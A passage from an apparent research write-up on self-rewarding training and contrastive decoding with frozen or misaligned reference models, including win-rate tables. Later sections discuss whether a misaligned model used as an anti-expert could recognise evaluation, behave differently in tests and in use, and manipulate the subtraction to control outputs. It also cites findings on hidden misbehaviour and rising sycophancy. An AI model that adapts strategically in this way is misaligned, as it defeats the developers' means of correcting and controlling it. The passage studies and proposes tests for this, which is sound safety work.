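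They compared the results with GPT-4's answers on a standard set of instructions. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| With the frozen first copy, four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| With the temporary next version too, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% |

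The frozen copy accounts for nearly all of the gain in the raw win rate and most of the gain in the corrected one. The full method's benefit varied across models. It raised the raw win rate from 18.1% to 35.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In all of these methods, the reference changes only because a developer copies the target's weights. The papers describe SPIN as a two-player game, but the old copy doesn't pursue a strategy. The experiments therefore show how contrast fades and how to preserve it, but not how a model with its own aims would behave.

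### Whether a real model would adapt

Current models show signs of recognising when someone is evaluating them, and in the experiments on conditional misalignment, even a request for code formatting could bring out hidden misbehaviour. A reference could therefore behave differently in tests and in use. To control the output, it would also have to infer that a method subtracts its predictions, estimate the target's probabilities and have some reason to interfere.

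No one seems to have published a test of whether a misaligned model changes its predictions when it is used as an anti-expert. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) lists uses of contrastive decoding such as reducing toxicity, reducing false statements and matching human preferences, but none that subtracts a deliberately misaligned model.

Some related work steers misaligned models instead of steering away from them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests whether misbehaviour increases when an original model is pushed along directions linked to misalignment, and whether it decreases when a misaligned model is pushed the other way. Both models are fixed checkpoints. The honesty-vector experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also steers a misaligned model, but neither experiment lets the model respond to the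 steering.

There is better evidence that training can change a reference even if the model does not behave strategically. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned misaligned models on labels derived from their own outputs. Two of its methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. A developer who trains a reference on such labels could therefore reduce one fault while worsening another.

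Training could also produce the controlling reference from the derivation above. If a developer trains the reference to improve the steered output's score, training favours any predictions that raise that score, even if they don't resemble bad behaviour. Any flaw in the score then carries over to the reference.

Researchers could test for deliberate adaptation fairly easily. They could give a misaligned model the same fixed texts with and without a notice that its predictions will be subtracted, and compare the probabilities it gives to good and bad continuations. Repeating this with a harmless notice of the same length would show how much any extra text changes the predictions. They should also test a model trained to manipulate the subtraction, to check that the comparison can detect manipulation.

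Until such tests exist, a small reference is safer than a large one if it works as well. GPT-2 anti-experts reduced toxicity in GPT-3, and a model as small as GPT-2 is unlikely to infer how a method uses its predictions.
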